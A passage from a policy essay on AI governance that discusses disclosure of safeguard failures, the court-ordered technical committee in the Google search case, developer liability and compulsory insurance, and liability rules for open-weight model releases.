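Disclosure lets buyers compare labs and lets researchers check their claims. Labs should publish how often a safeguard failed, but share the exact method of attack only with people who can fix the safeguard. A dispute in the Google case helps show how much competitors should see. Google wanted everything from other companies that the Technical Committee had considered in making a recommendation. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), Judge Mehta limited this to information the committee had relied on for important points, because companies might otherwise tell the committee less. Labs would also hold back if every incident report went straight to their rivals.

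Audits can go much deeper. The committee can interview Google's staff, inspect its systems and study its source code, all at Google's expense. Its members can't work for Google or a competitor while they serve or for a year afterwards. A court ordered this access for the sake of competition, and it is close to what Amodei wants outside evaluators to have. But the committee's job is to check compliance with the search judgment, and its findings are confidential. A member who found a dangerous fault in an AI model could tell the Justice Department, but would probably need the court's permission to tell a safety regulator. Future judgments should allow such warnings from the start.

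Liability for a model's outputs makes careless developers pay for the harm they cause, but it works less well when they have little money. A start-up with $5 million in assets that causes $100 million of harm can pay for only 5% of it. Compulsory insurance would help. To cover its expected loss, an insurer would need about $100,000 a year if it put the yearly chance of such an accident at 0.1%, and $2 million if it put the chance at 2%. A careful newcomer could probably afford the lower premium.

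Open-weight developers are the hardest to insure because strangers can alter their models after release. Making them pay for any resulting harm would end most open releases, but exempting them completely would reward a lab for publishing a model it knew to be dangerous. A reasonable compromise would be to hold them liable for harms that a competent test of the model without its safeguards would have revealed before release.
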